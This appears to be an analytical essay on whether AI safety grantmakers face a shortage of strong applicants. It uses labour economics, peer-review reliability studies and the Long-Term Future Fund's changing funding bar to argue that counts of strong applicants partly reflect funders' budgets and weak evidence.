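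Another commenter, Peter Slattery, suggested letting more people start by making very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who did well. If many of the people rejected by the usual selection process made good grants, the organisation would know that the process overlooks good candidates.

Other AI safety organisations also struggle to find strong applicants. Jobs in operations, and in running programmes that bring people into the field, reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places unfilled. Their staff may have thousands of applications to read and little time for each, so they probably miss some good people.

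For senior operations jobs, employers usually want someone with long experience who also cares about the risks from AI. They mostly find committed beginners and experienced people without that commitment. Like the firm looking for a programmer who knows about cows, they want two qualities that are each common but rarely found together. Wanting both may be reasonable, but employers could also hire an experienced manager and teach her about AI safety.

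These accounts deserve some caution. As of spring 2026, much of the published information about hiring in AI safety came from a few organisations that write a lot, including Coefficient Giving and MATS, a large training programme for researchers. Some claims about operations staff rested on unpublished data and a handful of interviews. There was also no solid public evidence that the field had too few founders, partly because the programmes that help founders start organisations had not published how many good candidates they saw. Muehlhauser may still be right about founders, but repeating his claim elsewhere adds no evidence for it.

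### What employers mean by a shortage

Economists have argued about complaints like these for decades. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, defined a shortage of workers as firms wanting to hire more people than they can find at the current wage. In the simplest theory, firms raise wages until the shortage disappears. Arrow showed that a shortage can last for years if demand keeps rising while wages catch up.

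His model covers many connected markets, but the idea is clear with just one. Let X be the number of unfilled jobs. Suppose that at any given wage the gap between jobs and workers grows by e jobs a year, and that each extra $1,000 of pay closes the gap by m jobs. Employers raise pay by k thousand dollars a year for each unfilled job. The shortage then changes according to

dX/dt = e − mkX,

so it grows from zero towards e/(mk) and stays there. If e is 100, m is 20 and k is 0.01, the shortage settles at 500 jobs and pay rises by $5,000 a year. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 250. Part of a lasting shortage therefore comes from employers' slowness to raise pay.

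In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), Arrow and Capron applied this reasoning to American engineers and scientists. Freeman and Salzman connect that argument to the sudden demand for engineers and physicists when the United States set out to overtake the Soviet Union in space. AI safety in 2026 is a plausible modern case, because the field's largest funder tripled its budget in about a year and nobody can train an experienced researcher that quickly.

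Following Arrow's model, one can also check a complaint about scarce talent by looking at whether pay is rising. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top people. That supports its claim that talent is scarce, at least for the kinds of people those grantees hire. A fund that complained of weak applicants while offering the same modest stipend every year would have a less convincing case, since it might attract better people by paying more.

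American manufacturers' claims of a skills shortage failed a check of this kind. In a 2011 survey sponsored by their trade association, 74% of firms agreed that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly hurt their ability to expand or become more productive. A later survey by the researchers Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver found that only 16% considered access to skilled workers a major obstacle to financial success. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap partly reflects the wording. But if firms had been competing for scarce production workers, those workers' wages should have been rising, and they were not. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that many such complaints come from employers who offer too little pay or expect recruits to arrive fully trained.

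Employers can also report hiring difficulties accurately when there is no shortage of qualified workers. The National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) accepted that American firms were struggling to hire IT workers, but added that high turnover and slow hiring would leave many jobs vacant even if there were enough qualified workers to fill them. Similarly, if a funder's staff identify 24 new gaps a year and take six months to find a founder for each, about 12 gaps will be open at any time, even if every search succeeds.

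### What the funder knows

Funders often refuse applicants for good reasons that critics can't see. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff have private information about the results of many of them. When Alexander asked why SFF could find good projects so quickly, Muehlhauser replied that he knew specific things about some of SFF's recent grantees that made him pessimistic. He also wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. An outsider who saw only those grantees' websites might reasonably think that Coefficient Giving had overlooked them.

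Outsiders can also be wrong about who lacks money. Alexander's examples were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, though he admitted he hadn't really thought the list through. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the previous year, though perhaps with less than Alexander wanted. Muehlhauser added that people sometimes hear about a group's funding gap when his organisation has just approved a very large grant to it.

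This private information is mostly about people the funder has already dealt with. A grantmaker who has read references for 50 applicants knows far more about them than any critic does, but she may know no more than the critic about a mathematician who has never applied. Her experience with applicants could also mislead her if they differ from people who don't apply. Muehlhauser is therefore better placed to judge whether Coefficient Giving has overlooked a particular organisation than to judge how many people could found a new one.

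One commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's explanations applied to each group seeking money. SFF could then give quickly to a good organisation that was only waiting in the queue, and look more closely at one whose plans had fallen below Coefficient Giving's bar. Coefficient Giving would find it harder to share confidential doubts, but even a partial list would save SFF from guessing why the largest funder in the field had left a funding gap.

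## How does judging by track record change the number of strong applicants?

Funders recognise good applicants largely by their legible track record, meaning past achievement that an outsider can check quickly, such as published papers, jobs held or a reference from someone the funder knows. Two fields with equally able researchers can differ a great deal in how many of them have such a record. The field where fewer do will seem to have fewer strong applicants, even if the people judging it are competent and fair.

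### Why assessors look at past work

Anyone can promise good results in a proposal, but finished research is harder to fake. It is also fairly quick to check, which helps a funder with hundreds of applications and few staff.

An applicant's track record can decide the outcome near a funder's bar. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Zhang describes a common kind of borderline applicant, who has just finished or is about to finish a degree at a leading university. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the project, while the fund's managers are not. The applicant seems interested and above average but not exceptional. Zhang says a more substantial track record would improve his opinion, as would signs of unusual talent or dedication. He thought the typical application of this kind fell just short of the bar the fund used until July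 2023, so a little more evidence could have been enough to get it funded.

Organisations usually have longer records than individuals. In the discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 post, one commenter suggested that a well-known research group might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF, because the group is easier to trust. Another commenter thought it mattered more whether the grantmakers already knew the applicant, since people they know are also more likely to be able to start an organisation.

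### A fair assessor with unreliable evidence

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps showed how an employer could treat equally able groups of workers differently without disliking either group. The employer has imperfect information about each person, so she also uses what she knows about the person's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed the idea further in 1977.

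The same reasoning applies to grants. Let q be an applicant's true quality and y the quality that the track record suggests. The record includes some luck and error, so y = q + e, where e averages zero. The reliability of the evidence, ρ, is the share of the variation in records that comes from real differences in quality:

ρ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the assessor's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

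estimate = ρ × y + (1 − ρ) × m,

where m is the average quality of the applicant's group. An outstanding record probably owes something to good luck, so the assessor pulls her estimate back towards the average. The less reliable the record, the further she pulls it.

Suppose a fund receives applications from 1,000 experimenters and 1,000 theorists. True quality is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fund supports anyone whose estimated quality is at least 1.5. About 67 people in each group (6.7%) have a true quality above that level and deserve a grant.

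For experimenters, the evidence has a reliability of 0.8. The estimate is 0.8y, so an experimenter needs a record y of at least 1.5/0.8 = 1.875. Records include errors, so they vary more than true quality, with a standard deviation of √(1/0.8), or about 1.12. The required record is therefore about 1.68 standard deviations above average, and 4.7% of experimenters reach it.

The evidence about theorists has a reliability of 0.3, so a theorist needs a record of 1.5/0.3 = 5. Theorists' records have a standard deviation of about 1.83, which puts 5 at 2.74 standard deviations above average. Only 0.3% of theorists reach that level. The fund finds about 47 strong experimenters and three strong theorists, although the two groups are equally good.

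In general, the share that clears this bar is 1 − Φ(1.5/√ρ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Reliability of the evidence | Record needed | Share clearing the bar | Average true quality of those who clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.875 | 4.7% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7% | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.3% | 1.67 |

The assessor in this example isn't prejudiced. She uses the same bar for everyone, she is right that the groups have the same average, and she makes the best estimate she can from the evidence. If she took records at face value instead, about 21% of theorists would seem to be above 1.5, but those theorists' true quality would average only 0.76, so she would be wasting much of the fund's money.

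She also can't recover the missing theorists just by lowering the bar. If she lowered it to 0.92 for theorists, she would fund 47 of them too, but their true quality would average about 1.15, compared with 1.87 for the experimenters. The pool includes excellent theorists, but she can't tell them apart from a much larger number of ordinary ones.

Aigner and Cain pointed out that unreliable evidence alone doesn't make Phelps's employer pay one group less on average. She pays each worker according to her estimate, so she overpays some and underpays others by the same total amount. A grant is usually all or nothing, so a theorist whose estimate is 1.4 gets no money, and the errors don't cancel out in the same way.

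The effect reverses if the bar is low. About 82% of theorists and 71% of experimenters would clear a bar of −0.5, because pulling estimates towards the average helps people whose records look bad. Research funders usually reject more people than they accept, so the high-bar example is the one that applies to them.

A funder could also make matters worse by misreading its own results. Suppose it sees three strong theorists and 47 strong experimenters, and concludes that the average theorist is worse, at −0.5 instead of 0. Because the group average has a weight of 0.7 in a theorist's estimate, every theorist's estimate falls by 0.35. Fewer than four theorists in 10,000 would then clear the bar, which would seem to confirm that the field was weak. The same mistake about experimenters would lower each of their estimates by only 0.1.

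Reliability improves as people build longer records. If each year of work gives independent evidence with reliability ρ, then k years together have a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one year of evidence has a reliability of 0.3, three years have a reliability of about 0.56, and 2.3% of theorists would then clear the bar. That is more than seven times as many as after one year, although none of them has become a better researcher. A young field can therefore look short of talent partly because its members haven't had time to prove themselves, and a funder that waits for proof won't pay for that time.

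### How well do assessors predict results?

The reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, and AI safety funders have published too little to replace them with real figures. The best evidence about assessors' accuracy comes from the NIH, whose reviewers rank each proposal against others on a percentile scale from 0 (best) to 100.

In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of about 137,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and patents that resulted. Among researchers in the same field and year with similar past publications, grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents based on the research. Before Li and Agha adjusted for past publications, the gap in citations was about 20%. Reviewers therefore learned something from the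 proposals that they couldn't have got from a CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much less encouraging conclusion from the same data. It looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

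The two results are more compatible than they sound. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation, and a straight-line relationship of this size would explain roughly 0.6% of the variation in citations. Scores can therefore predict averages across thousands of grants but be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may be able to identify the top 2% and the weak proposals, but not to rank those in between, where most funders have to set their cutoff.

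Neither analysis shows how reliable the scores are, because citations are a poor measure of a project's worth and also depend on reputation. A famous researcher may get both better scores and more citations for the same work, and Li and Agha could adjust for fame only to the extent that their data captured it.

Both papers also cover only projects that the NIH funded. Li and Agha left out rejected proposals because a project that produces little without a grant may have lacked the money. They thought it unlikely that the NIH was systematically rejecting the most promising research, since better scores went with better results among the funded grants. But that pattern may not hold for rejected proposals. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and NIH officials had presumably funded these as exceptions. These grants did better than their scores would suggest. Reviewers evidently undervalued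 some good projects, but officials had chosen these, so the typical rejected project may have been much worse.

Researchers can also study reliability by checking whether reviewers agree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues imitated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They reported in 2018 that reviewers of the same application did not agree about its quality at all. Pier explains in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but they differed in how many points they took off for a given number of weaknesses.

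That result sounds worse than it is, because the reviewers were comparing good proposals with excellent ones. The NIH had eventually funded every proposal, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. *When zero may not be zero* uses real NIH scores to show that measured agreement can easily fall to zero when researchers look only at top proposals, even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. But agreement was still low in a later experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not received funding.

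The largest recent evidence comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from four funders, starting with nearly 135,000. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability, the funders would have needed eight to 14 reviewers per application.

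In the invented example, a fund with reliabilities like the Norwegian averages would recognise between 1.7% and 3.1% of applicants as strong, although 6.7% were. With one reviewer at a reliability of 0.18, it would recognise about one in 5,000 applicants. These figures are probably too high, because Hesselberg and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers, and reviewers who share a mistaken taste agree even though they are wrong.

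Choosing more specialised reviewers may not reduce disagreement. In the Norwegian data, experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more. These experts may see real difficulties that a generalist would miss, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Longer and more thorough reviews reduced disagreement by only about 6%.

Reviewers can be especially likely to disagree about the applications that a funder would count as strong. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* checked whether pairs of reviewers put the same application on the same side of a hypothetical pass mark. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. A funder can therefore be much more confident about how many poor applications it received than about how many strong ones.

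New ideas seem to suffer most from this. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader note in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that science agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel proposals are less likely to get high scores from everyone. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another dislikes can lose to one that both find fairly good. Much conceptual alignment research probably faces this problem.

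### How two funders ranked theoretical work

Two of the fictional grants that Zhang and Parikh wrote for the LTFF are for people who might do theoretical research. One would give $55,000 to a highly recommended applicant with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, who wants to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced but narrow AI models fail. It is in the top tier, which the fund would support even if it had only $100,000. The other, several tiers lower, is for the computer science graduate who wants to move into agent foundations after a disappointing first grant.

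Comparing the two grants suggests that recommendations and past results matter a lot, and that the managers had no objection to theorists as such. But the grants also differ in cost and subject, and the higher-ranked project may not count as conceptual research because it is about existing AI models. To find out whether the managers undervalued agent foundations, Zhang and Parikh would have needed to describe the same person, with the same record, asking for the same sum to do an experiment instead.

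Experimental work appears in the low tiers too. The agent foundations grant is in the same tier as $11,000 for human evaluations in a comparison of ways to fine-tune language models. One tier lower is a junior software engineer's request for $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution. Zhang and Parikh also warn that they left out much of what they would normally know about how well each applicant suited the project. The list therefore gives little evidence of a bias against conceptual research, but even an unbiased fund could find few strong theorists if their track records were harder to judge.

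A funder's published priorities are more direct evidence of what it prefers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 areas it hoped to support. It starred eight favourites and marked three others with a dagger to show that it would have a high bar for them, and it advised applicants with a choice to avoid those three. The two areas closest to conceptual alignment research both had daggers. They were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Corrigibility and agent foundations had no areas of their own, although a proposal on either might have fitted under one of these two.

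Open Philanthropy said elsewhere in the call that making superhuman AI trustworthy seemed to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory, so the daggers don't necessarily show that it disliked theory. The third dagger was for building language models whose reasoning is easier to follow, which is largely an engineering problem. One of the starred areas was estimating how often a model will misbehave from the structure of its internal activity, when the misbehaviour is too rare to find by sampling. Theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly had neither mark.

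Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and said it was not trying to rank research by objective importance. Its judgements about research in other areas could therefore be less reliable. An evaluator who has read widely on testing language models can probably tell a good test from a poor one after a few pages, but may need weeks to form a view on a new theory of agency.

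In the invented example, if the assessor raised the bar for theorists from 1.5 to 2, fewer than one in 7,000 would clear it, although 2.3% of them would be that good. She has already allowed for the poor evidence by pulling her estimates towards the average. If she only wants to maximise the average quality of what she funds, she has no reason to raise the bar as well. She would need another reason, such as a belief that weak theoretical work does harm or takes too long to assess.

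Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through the call and had much more available if the applications were good enough, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the daggers. But the call does not show how many people applied in each area or how well they did. A low number of conceptual applications would be hard to interpret anyway, because Open Philanthropy had advised people to choose something else.

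Jacob Tsimerman's Fields Medal makes his track record about as easy to judge as one can be, and the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, was quick to back his institute in 2026. The funder may want theoretical research but find most theorists hard to assess, or its view of theory may have changed between 2025 and 2026. One case can't show which explanation is right.

### Could funding weak work damage a field?

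Funders have good reason to rely on track records and to be strict with applicants who lack them. Among NIH grants, a researcher's earlier funding and productivity have predicted moderately well how often the resulting papers were cited. Reputation explains part of this, but a funder that ignored past work would lose some of its best evidence.

An LTFF manager gave another reason for strictness in 2021, after a commenter proposed funding anyone above a certain level of talent and worrying less about the project. The manager replied that weak work lowers the quality of a young field and attracts more weak work, because clever newcomers find the existing work amateurish and go elsewhere. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which mainstream scientists are very sceptical of. She doubted that most of the weak work the fund might support would do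 as much damage as it had in cryonics, but thought it would affect who wanted to join.

Cryonics only weakly supports this. Nobody has revived a frozen person, so scientists have an obvious reason to doubt the field however professional its supporters are. The general point is still plausible, because a gifted mathematician who reads three confused papers on corrigibility may reasonably decide not to read any more.

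A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* made a stronger version of the argument, claiming that the typical researcher in a field, rather than the best, decides which work becomes popular. Popular findings in psychology failed to replicate because the typical psychologist didn't know enough statistics to spot bad studies. In cancer research, clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, so the field makes some progress despite a lot of waste. Alignment has no such test, and the commenter expected that if a government put $100 billion into it, useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would decide who got the next grants.

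Another participant replied that even a horribly inefficient system produces more than a few hundred hobbyists do, and someone else noted that alignment was still smaller than linguistics. Spending the $100 billion in the argument is also very different from funding another dozen theorists through a small fund. A dozen people are unlikely to take over a field's standards, although they could take up a lot of its senior researchers' time.

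If weak work does harm, an assessor has a sound reason to hold theorists to a higher standard. Consider two applicants in the invented example who both have an estimated quality of 1.5. The experimenter has about a 0.04% chance of being worse than the average researcher, while the theorist has a chance of nearly 4%, because the evidence about her is much weaker. Aigner and Cain made a similar point that employers who dislike risk may offer less to workers they find harder to judge. An assessor who sets a higher standard for this reason still isn't prejudiced against theorists, but she will report even fewer strong ones.

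The commenter who had argued for funding talent was not persuaded by the LTFF manager, and pointed out that academics often fail to recognise important research even when they have the finished paper. The commenter cited a list of 34 pieces of Nobel Prize-winning work that peer reviewers had rejected. A small fund judging plans in a hurry would presumably do worse. The commenter also thought that most weak papers are simply forgotten, and that funding only what others are likely to admire would drive out original thinkers.

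The manager answered that the LTFF had deliberately chosen managers with different views, gave a lot of weight to one manager's strong enthusiasm, and had made many grants that some managers would have refused. This is a sensible response to unreliable evidence, because averaging opinions tends to eliminate the proposals that people disagree about most. But the approach only helps an applicant if at least one manager understands the work well enough to be enthusiastic.

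Alignment has no clear test of progress, which makes dilution more dangerous but also makes a strict bar less accurate. At a reliability of 0.3, the bar of 1.5 keeps out nearly all of the weak theorists, but also at least 64 of the 67 good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a weak theorist does compared with the good a strong one could do, which neither side of the debate has measured.

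A small pilot grant can give a funder better evidence before it makes a larger decision. A second year of work would raise the reliability in the example from 0.3 to 0.46, and about 14 theorists in 1,000 would then clear the bar instead of three. But the funder would first have to pay for work by many people who turn out to be ordinary. A funder that is very worried about dilution will be reluctant to do that, and will still see about three strong theorists in 1,000.

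## Is a bar that funders set themselves evidence about researchers?

A fund may report only three strong theorists among 1,000 applicants because it has little evidence about the others or because it has set a high bar. Funders set their own bars, based partly on how much money they have. Donors may therefore learn about the fund's budget from such a report, but very little about the researchers.

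The argument has four steps:

1. A strong applicant is one who clears the funder's bar.
2. The funder sets its bar where its money runs out.
3. The number of strong applicants therefore depends on how much money the funder has.
4. A small number of strong applicants can't, by itself, show that money isn't the limit.

Let N(t) be the number of applications whose quality is at least t, and suppose each project costs c. A funder with a budget of B lowers its bar t until c × N(t) = B, so it counts

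strong applicants = N(t) = B/c.

If a funder calls applicants strong only when it can afford to fund them, the number of strong applicants it reports depends on its budget rather than the quality of the field. A fund with $1 million for $50,000 projects will report 20 strong applicants whether the field has 20 excellent researchers or 500. With $2 million, it will report 40. In each case it can truthfully say that it funded every strong applicant, because it counted only the applicants it funded as strong.

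Either of the argument's first two steps can fail. A funder that always lowered its bar until the money ran out would have none left, so one that reports unspent money must have set its bar some other way. Managers may also consider an applicant strong but not fund them, as happened in 2023 when the LTFF's managers put on hold some projects that were above their bar. The argument most weakens claims that rest only on a count of successful applicants. Checking a claim based on unspent money instead requires finding out why the funder didn't lower its bar.

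### How the LTFF's bar moved

The LTFF's funding bar, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 by August. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the managers estimated what the bar would be under different budgets for the next six months. Each example below is a fictional composite of real applications, and the fund would probably not have supported it with the amount in the row above.

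| Money for six months | Bar | Example of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | Four months of a senior contractor's time at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A physics doctoral student's four-month move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Two weeks of a lawyer's work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety ($2,500) |
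| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A project management workshop for staff at organisations in the field ($10,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI ($75,000) |

The top and bottom rows are the least realistic. With only $100,000, many of the managers would probably have quit, and the rest would have spent their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, they might have looked for better projects or saved some of the money instead of lowering the bar that far.

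An applicant could go from strong to weak, or the reverse, just because the funders moved their bar. Zhang thought the typical borderline graduate he described would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so she would have counted as strong in October 2022 but not in December. The same is true of the computer science graduate who wanted to move into agent foundations, whom the managers placed in the $7.5 million tier. A count of strong applicants in conceptual alignment research would have included that graduate at the old bar but not at the new one.

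A high bar can make a subject look as if no one works on it. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a questioner asked about research on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences. Zhang (2023) expected the bar to fall and thought that borderline projects on digital sentience could then compete with AI safety grants.

The scores also depended on the bar. Managers mostly estimated how likely an application was to reach the bar, rather than how much good it would do per dollar. A score of 2.6 in the spring of 2023 therefore meant roughly "probably good enough to fund at the moment". If the managers' idea of good enough changed along with the bar, the same proposal could have received a different score a year earlier, so a change in average scores would be poor evidence that applicants had improved. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) estimated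 how many of its earlier grants the new bar would have ruled out, it acknowledged that it had to assume its ratings had been consistent.

One manager compared each proposal with a "breakeven" grant, meaning one only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether three breakeven grants would do more good. This is a sensible way to choose between proposals, but the breakeven grant gets better when money becomes scarce, so every proposal looks worse by comparison. For example, in February 2022 the LTFF granted $200,000, on Zhang's recommendation, to three engineers to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. Zhang's notes show that in June 2023 he still thought well of the team but was less sure of the grant's value, partly because the field had lost so much funding that $200,000 was arguably a much bigger sacrifice than a year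 earlier.

### From too few applications to too little money

In 2022, an LTFF manager said on an online forum that great applications were "absolutely" scarcer than money, and urged anyone with a good project to apply. In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported the opposite in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. He wrote that for years grantmakers had mostly told him they had money left after funding everything they found promising, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two.

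Wentworth had an LTFF grant but wasn't a grantmaker, and said he was relying mostly on word of mouth. His best example was a new funding round, Lightspeed Grants, which had reportedly received far more applications that met a basic standard of promise than it could fund. That is better evidence than a count of winners, because the standard didn't depend on what the round could afford. One commenter dated the change to the collapse of FTX several months earlier, so Wentworth may have noticed it late.

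We can roughly separate the effects of lower donations, a higher bar, and more and better applications by working out what it would have cost the LTFF to keep its bar at 2.0.

The LTFF paid out about $10 million in 2022, according to Zhang, or $5 million per half-year, mostly at the old bar. By August 2023, the managers thought that $7.5 million of projects would clear a bar of 2.0 in six months. Applications had risen 30%, from 69 a month to 90, which would raise the $5 million to $6.5 million. Better or more expensive applications would account for the other $1 million. That $1 million is uncertain, because EA Funds (2023) puts the LTFF's 2022 payments at $12 million. If that is right, the rise in the number of applications would explain the whole increase.

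Meanwhile, the fund's money had dropped from at least $5 million per half-year to about $1 million in hand or firmly promised. At the old bar, it would have been $6.5 million short, $4 million because it had less money and $2.5 million because it had more and better applications. The $4 million overstates the loss, since some donors would keep giving. EA Funds expected about $700,000 from individuals over six months, or $2.1 million after Open Philanthropy added $2 for every $1. That would shrink the gap to $4.4 million, with slightly more than half due to the applications. Wentworth's reversal therefore probably had two causes of similar size.

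The higher bar hid part of the shortage of money but didn't cause it. When the LTFF raised its bar from 2.0 to 2.5, the amount it wanted to spend fell from $7.5 million to $5 million, so $2.5 million of projects no longer counted as good research it couldn't afford. If the managers had kept raising the bar until $1 million was enough, they could have announced that they had money for every strong applicant, and donors would have heard that the fund didn't need more, even though its funds were at their lowest.

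Managers who looked at the same applications also disagreed about how much more money they could use well. Lawrence Chan, who had just assessed a batch of AI safety proposals, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of more than about $2 million. Both thought the fund was short of money in August 2023. If it had received another $3 million, Chan might still have thought so, while Habryka might have seen the quality of the applications as the problem.

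By 13 September, the appeal had brought in $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution. Zhang wrote that the LTFF was no longer "very" short of money but could still make good grants with more. The fund could spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. That spending would cover everything in the $1 million tier and about half of what the $5 million tier added. It is hard to say whether money limited the fund at that point without specifying how much more money is meant.

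### What has changed since

By November 2024, applicants near the Long-Term Future Fund's bar looked impressive. In one entry in the fund's fictionalised list of borderline grants that year, someone who had published at major machine learning venues and grown a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150 requested $60,000 for six months' research on deception by language models. Zhang's typical borderline applicant in 2023 had no exceptional achievements. This suggests that the bar had risen a long way, but the 2024 list describes each person's achievements at length, while the 2023 list left most of them out.

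The Long-Term Future Fund said in announcing its early 2025 round that there were now many more good projects to support, but that money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible. It returned to rounds partly to reset its bar. Managers who see a whole round at once can set the bar exactly where the money runs out, which makes the second step of the argument almost literally true.

In November 2024, *EAIF isn’t currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) told donors that the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the LTFF's sister fund for community-building, was not short of money. Some readers took this to mean that the field needed little more of the work the fund paid for. By May 2025 the fund was asking for donations, because Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas and its former grantees were applying, and because the fund's managers had gone looking for applicants. The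 EA Infrastructure Fund's *EAIF is now more funding constrained* says that a shortage of money at the fund depends mainly on its own reserves and the particular applications it has received, and shouldn't be read as a sign of the field's health.

In 2026, large sums from AI companies' employees were on their way. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders now had billions of dollars to give away. He doubted that evaluators' time was the largest obstacle to spending it well, and was more worried about whether the field could notice important ideas that others had underrated. The LTFF's successor is preparing for a field with plenty of money and too few organisations, but it began with only about $1 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund could spend several times that.

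### Bars that don't depend on the budget

The argument fails if a funder sets its bar by something outside its own budget and applicants. The natural choice is the best other use of the money. Let λ be the good that a dollar would do there. The funder supports a project with value v and cost c only if

v/c ≥ λ.

The number of projects that pass this test doesn't depend on the funder's budget. If a fund has $3 million and the projects that pass cost only $500,000 in total, it has $2.5 million left, and another donation wouldn't lead to any more grants. The fund can then reasonably say that it lacks projects good enough to beat the alternative. But that conclusion applies only to people who applied and whose merit the managers recognised.

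The LTFF's bar of 2.5 was partly of this kind. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, estimated it from the gaps in other organisations' budgets and the resources available across the field. The target of spending $1 million a month followed from her estimate, so it didn't depend on how much donors had given, and the managers could measure any shortfall against it. The fund later raised the bar to 2.9 because it was short of cash, and that rise is a much better example of the circular argument.

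Bergal's method is weaker for judging the whole field. After FTX collapsed, many good organisations lost funding, so a dollar given to them would do more good, and λ rose. The LTFF was right to raise its bar. But if every funder does this, they will all count fewer strong applicants after a fall in donations, even though the researchers are the same. A fund that gives away a few million dollars a year can treat the value of the best other use of its money as fixed, but Coefficient Giving can't, because its own spending affects how good the remaining opportunities are.

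Copying another funder's bar has the same weakness. The Infrastructure Fund's target in 2023 was $800,000 a month, based on the share of its past spending that its managers believed would clear Open Philanthropy's bar. They had only brief advice from Open Philanthropy and hadn't checked whether it agreed with them. Such a bar doesn't depend on the fund's own donations, but it rises and falls with Open Philanthropy's.

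A funder could set its bar by comparison with a cause unrelated to AI safety, but the bar would still depend on how much money the funder expects to have later. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. It said the main reason was that it expected more donations in future years. The charities' ability to use money presumably hadn't improved that much since December. A rich funder may leave money unspent because its managers think today's applicants are weak or because they expect better ones in ten years.

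The LTFF had less reason than Open Philanthropy to save money for later grants. It evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, and its managers intended to respond to a windfall by seeking more applications and lowering the bar. Unspent money was therefore better evidence about current applicants at the LTFF than at Open Philanthropy, which tried to find the best grants over decades.

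One LTFF manager tried to set a standard based on the long run rather than the current budget. His benchmark was an alignment researcher who is only just worth funding at about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, paying that researcher indefinitely is equivalent to spending $100,000/0.10, or $1 million, today. He thought this researcher would be only slightly better than an applicant well below the LTFF's bar in September 2023. On that view, the fund was refusing people whom the field ought to support over the longer term. His figures were guesses and assumed that AI safety would still have one dominant donor in 2028. But a benchmark like his doesn't change whenever a fund has a bad quarter, and other people can dispute it.

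The best evidence of a limited pool is that, before November 2022, the LTFF never had enough applications scoring above 2.0 to spend $7.5 million in six months. The managers weren't raising the bar to save money, so the circular argument doesn't explain the shortage.

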